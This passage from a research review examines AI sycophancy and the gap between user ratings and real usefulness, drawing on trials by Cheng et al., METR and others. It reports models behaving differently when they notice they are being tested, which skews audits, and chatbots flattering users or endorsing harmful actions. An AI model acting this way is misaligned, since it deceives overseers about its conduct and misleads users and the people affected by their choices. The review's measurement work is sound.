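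Newer models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural audit. A judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

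The effect on a sycophancy score could be considerable. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of conversations when it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested, and in 6% otherwise. If it acts on that suspicion in 43% of audit conversations, the audit will measure a rate of 4.3%, while ordinary users experience 6%. If the model flattered more during tests, the audit would overstate the rate instead.

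Grading real conversations avoids this problem because they contain no test for the model to detect. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading prompts so that other companies can measure their own chatbots the same way.

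## Trials comparing people's ratings with what helped them

Randomised trials can show, on average, how the same users would have responded to a different reply, which the Claude ratings can't. Researchers have run such trials on personal advice and programming, measuring both what people thought of the AI and how it affected their judgement or work.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. Before the trials, they measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

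- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a newspaper-style advice column.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000.
- 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

The models endorsed the user far more often than people did, but the published figures are easy to misread. The abstract says the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans, and the journal's summary calls them nearly 50% more sycophantic. Both figures are differences in percentage points. In the October 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the results for advice requests show that among replies that took a clear position, people endorsed the user in 39% and the models in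 87% on average. That is 48 percentage points more, or 2.2 times as often. A 49% increase over the human rate would be only 58%.

Most replies took no clear position, and these rates leave them out. Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of cases and people did so in 12%, which narrows the gap from 48 points to 13. Two of the smaller models endorsed the user no more often than people did.

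On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". But a model that guessed at random would also side with about half the posters. To tell bias from guessing, researchers need to know how often the same model sides with posters whom the readers cleared, since a model that favours users would side with nearly all of them.

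The models also endorsed 47% of the possibly harmful actions, again counting only clear replies. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular model. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What sycophantic advice did to people

The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The *Science* version added a third, for a total of 2,405 people, all in the United States.

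In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that took their side or one that said they were in the wrong.

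In the remaining experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies relative to the disapproving ones, in points on scales that end at 7.

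| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
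| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic advice made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change, and they rated it more highly. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had a view of what had happened.

Cheng and colleagues also express these effects as percentages, which depend on how the scale is numbered. The 25% increase in feeling in the right after the live chat is a rise from about 4.2 to 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, not a 25% increase in the number of people who thought they were right. On a scale numbered from 0 to 6, the same answers would have given an increase of 33%.

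Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after disapproving advice and 50% after sycophantic advice. The letters are the study's closest measure of behaviour, but they were part of a survey, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised or whether an apology helped.

Advice in a warm, chatty style influenced people's judgement about as much as advice in a neutral style. In the 801-person experiment, the researchers gave participants identical replies but told some that a human had written them and others that an AI had. Participants who were told a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the reply changed the other group's judgement just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't show that someone has resisted bad advice.

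People may also fail to notice that an assistant is flattering them. According to Stanford (2026), the university where most of the researchers work, the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". In the live chats, participants in both groups described the chatbot as objective or unbiased about equally often (7% and 8% of written comments). This is weak evidence, because nobody asked them directly whether the chatbot was flattering them. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that flattery feels good and people aren't really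 aware of the danger.

### Whether the advice was worse

The experiments show clearly that the two kinds of advice had different effects, but less clearly that the sycophantic advice was worse in every case. For the imagined disputes, the standard was Reddit readers' verdict, and those readers have their own norms and hear only one side. Cheng and colleagues found similar results for the models when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead, but crowdworkers also know only what the poster wrote.

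There was no verdict on who was right in people's own conflicts. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which a reasonable person could side with either party, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, so the disapproving chatbot gave them worse advice and they were right to rate it lower.

The researchers also left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference in how right people felt could therefore come partly from sycophancy making them more certain and partly from disapproval making them doubt themselves. A future trial could separate these effects by asking people how right they feel before and after the chat. It could also include an adviser that helps the user think about the other person's view without giving a verdict. The sycophantic chatbot did this in fewer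 than 10% of its replies.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers who train on immediate ratings have probably already made their models more sycophantic. They didn't train a model to test this, but their results allow a rough estimate of how often ratings would favor a sycophantic chatbot. In the live chats, users rated the sycophantic chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the other one's. The confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the other one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference that raised a policy's agreement from 20% to 65% at β = 5 in the section on the theory of sycophancy.

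The effect on a commercial model could be much smaller, because this comparison was with a chatbot told to condemn the user. A commercial model would more often produce either warm agreement or tactful criticism, which people might rate almost equally.

### Programmers' preferences and their speed

Programming gives researchers a less disputable outcome, since they can test whether code works and time how long it took to write. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while others had either an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed or a chat window. The models couldn't see the task descriptions, so programmers had to convey what they wanted, as they would at work.

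People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. In the table, the time differences combine autocomplete and chat where both were available.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |
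| GPT-4o | 60 seconds shorter | chat only | 6.9 |

A company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by their ratings, or by how often people accepted their suggestions, would have picked the smaller one, which saved no time. Programmers complained that the larger model's autocomplete ignored the code they had already written. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, compared with five for the other models, which annoyed people but had no significant effect on their performance.

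Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is too strong a conclusion from four models with about 25 to 35 people in each condition. The mismatch comes mainly from CodeLlama 34B, and its saving of 64 seconds could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The evidence is stronger in the direct chat comparison, where people using the larger CodeLlama finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using the smaller one (confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Ratings also partly matched performance, since people rated both GPT models above CodeLlama 7B and worked faster with them.

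Part of the mismatch came from counting accepted suggestions, since programmers often accept one just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. When the researchers instead checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, both CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 did better than CodeLlama 7B, in line with the time savings. Companies can easily collect this measure without asking users any new questions.

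Programmers also rated chat higher than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both. AI assistance cut the time for data manipulation tasks by 26.3% but increased it for algorithmic problems by 11.4%, a difference that a single helpfulness score at the end of the session doesn't show.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Even experienced people can misjudge how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

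The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers' later estimate implies 80.

This result is now historical, because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before mid-2025. They were also experts working in familiar code. A few months earlier, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that 96 Google engineers finished a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown it found as proof that AI tools were generally useless.

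A follow-up with newer tools began in August 2025. METR (February 2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and that 47 new developers finished 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than it measured, because the trial had become hard to run. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes the cases where AI helps most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

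The evidence for the original gap between belief and measurement is therefore stronger than the evidence for its present size. METR has since relied partly on self-reports, with safeguards. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the question's wording.

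Someone who builds a handsome dashboard in an hour instead of a day saves a lot of time on a task that may hardly matter, and will overrate the tool if they count all of that time as usefulness. We can't tell from the survey whether even the lower figures are right. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the added value.

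### The effort behind a good result

*From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) examines whether ratings reflect the effort a conversation takes. In one of its two datasets, people worked with an AI agent to plan a trip, analyse a table or write a summary of related research. In the other, 42 participants used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis and produce a chart.

An AI judge scored the quality of each result against a rubric. The researchers measured the user's effort by adding the tokens the user wrote to half the tokens the AI wrote, since reading is usually quicker than writing. A user who wrote 200 tokens and received 1,000 would have an effort score of 700.

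Sessions of equal quality varied widely in length. Among the best-rated travel plans, the shortest session took 854 tokens and the longest 60,324, about 70 times as many. If users took their effort into account, they should have rated longer sessions lower than shorter ones of similar quality. The last column of the table tests this with the correlation between ratings and session length, adjusted for quality. A negative number means that ratings fell as sessions got longer.

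| Dataset | What users rated | Sessions | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Quality of the outcome | 155 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Agent tasks | Communication | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Agent tasks | Satisfaction | 184 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Charts | Speed | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Charts | Effectiveness | 42 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Charts | Confidence in the result | 42 | 0.00 | +0.41 |

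Satisfaction with the agents was the only rating that reliably fell as cost rose, and that correlation is weak. Confidence in the charts rose with cost, even though longer chart sessions tended to produce worse charts (a correlation of −0.48 between cost and quality). People may have felt surer of a chart because they had put more work into it.

With about 40 sessions, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.3 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The correlations for communication, speed and effectiveness were too small for the study to detect an effect, so users may still have taken session length into account. Session length also wasn't randomly assigned. People with difficult requests probably had longer conversations, and a user who asked more questions may have had good reason to feel confident.

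The correlations with quality are more surprising, since all six are close to zero. Users may have been hardly able to tell good results from bad ones, or the AI judge's scores may have left out what users cared about. Two of the researchers scored a sample of results with the same rubrics and mostly agreed with the judge (correlations of 0.68 and 0.74), but the plans weren't made for them. A traveller might sensibly prefer a lower-scoring plan that fits their own habits.

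In the research summaries, quality rose with the amount of conversation (+0.55), probably because further discussion made the text more complete. Rewarding short conversations on every task would therefore make the system worse at writing these summaries.

### Which gaps better evaluation can close

Ratings can differ from usefulness when the rater can't see an error. This happened with the robot hand and with programs that failed only on unusual inputs. Developers can reduce the problem by giving raters more tests, more time or access to the source. In the coding study, tracking which accepted suggestions stayed in the program also helped. None of these methods works when nobody has the missing information, as when the only evidence about a quarrel is one person's account.

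People can also give a rating too early, before they know the outcome, as in the shopping experiment. Asking later helps if they have learned the outcome by then and still judge it by the same standard.

Effort is probably the easiest omission to correct, because software can record time and text without asking the user. Suppose two assistants produce equally good travel plans, but one takes ten minutes of the user's time and the other takes forty. If people rate only the plans, each assistant wins half the comparisons, and a reward model doesn't learn to prefer the faster one. A reward based on confidence might even favour the slower one. Adding a penalty for the user's time would fix this example, but the developer would have to set its weight separately for each kind of task, and the recorded time would still not measure attention or frustration.

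It is harder to stop people from rating answers highly because they enjoy being agreed with. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, giving answers a neutral tone or labelling them as AI-generated did not protect people's judgement. Asking users to rate the answers again later may not help either, since many Claude users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings. Developers need evidence from someone other than the flattered user. They could use raters with no stake in the matter, who slightly preferred the less agreeable answers in the Community Alignment data when users made invalid moral claims. The other party to a quarrel would know more, but a company can hardly ask that person to rate the advice.

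These causes also need different remedies when they occur together. Suppose a founder shows a chatbot a weak business plan with an addition error, and gives the chatbot's praise a thumbs-up. A calculator would correct the rating if the founder had missed the error, but not if the founder knew about it and wanted encouragement. A developer who has only the thumbs-up can't know which remedy to try.

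### The case for ratings

Ratings often track quality. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, programmers gave their highest scores to the chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which were also among the models that saved time. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred models that also made things up less often. People may still recognise a very bad model even if their ratings of similar models correlate poorly with outcomes.

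Enjoyment can also be a real benefit, because a tool that makes a tedious job pleasant is worth something even if the job takes as long as before. Some of METR's developers wanted to keep using AI whether or not it saved time, and one compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The median respondent in METR's 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence of productivity, because answers varied widely and an employer usually gets most of the benefit of faster work. It is better evidence that people value the tools, though no one actually gave up any pay.

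The same argument is weaker for advice that affects someone else. A user may reasonably want comfort after a quarrel, and a chatbot can sympathise without saying the user did nothing wrong. But if the comfort makes an apology less likely, the other person is worse off too, and they don't get to rate the response.

Outcome measures also have flaws of their own, because each is a proxy for something broader:

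- An apology usually repairs a relationship, but someone with an abusive partner may need to stop apologising.
- Time saved ignores quality. Some of METR's developers wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they could use AI.
- The amount of code ignores whether anyone needed it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate assumes that each new line is as good as an old one, and others at METR disagree with it.

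A developer who trained on any of these instead of ratings could run into the same overriding and drift. For instance, a model rewarded for saving time might stop writing tests. Imai and colleagues point out that giving a student the answer straight away keeps the conversation short but can defeat the purpose of the exercise.
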